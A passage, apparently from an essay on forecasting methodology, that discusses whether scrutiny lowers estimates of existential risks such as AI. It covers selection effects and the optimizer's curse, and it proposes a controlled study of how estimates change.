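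In the older cases, such as the nitrogen fire, worry did fall, sometimes to almost nothing, but critics had a calculation to check or a forecast date to wait for. Nobody in the tournament or the 2023 project produced anything comparable for AI. Participants exchanged arguments that had been public for years, so the small changes show how more debate affects estimates, but very little about how a decisive result would.

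Selection also distorts what we see, and can do so in both directions. Forecasters ask about AI, pandemics and nuclear war because these were already at the top of many lists, and the optimizer's curse gives a reason to expect such estimates to fall. But people stop publishing estimates for a risk once critics have refuted it. In the earlier example of a panel that passed 27 of 100 proposals, a reader who follows only the risks that people still write about will see 27 estimates more than triple and none fall, although the average across all 100 stayed the same.

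A fair test would start with a list of proposed risks compiled before anyone had reviewed them, with a probability for each, and would keep collecting estimates for all of them, even those that no longer interested anyone. It would also need to control for the effect of news. The organisers could ask two similar groups for estimates at the start and end of the same six months and have only one group study the risks in between. If both groups' estimates rose by the same amount, events would be the likely cause. If the estimates of the group that studied fell relative to the other group's for most of the risks, that would be evidence that scrutiny lowers estimates of existential risk.
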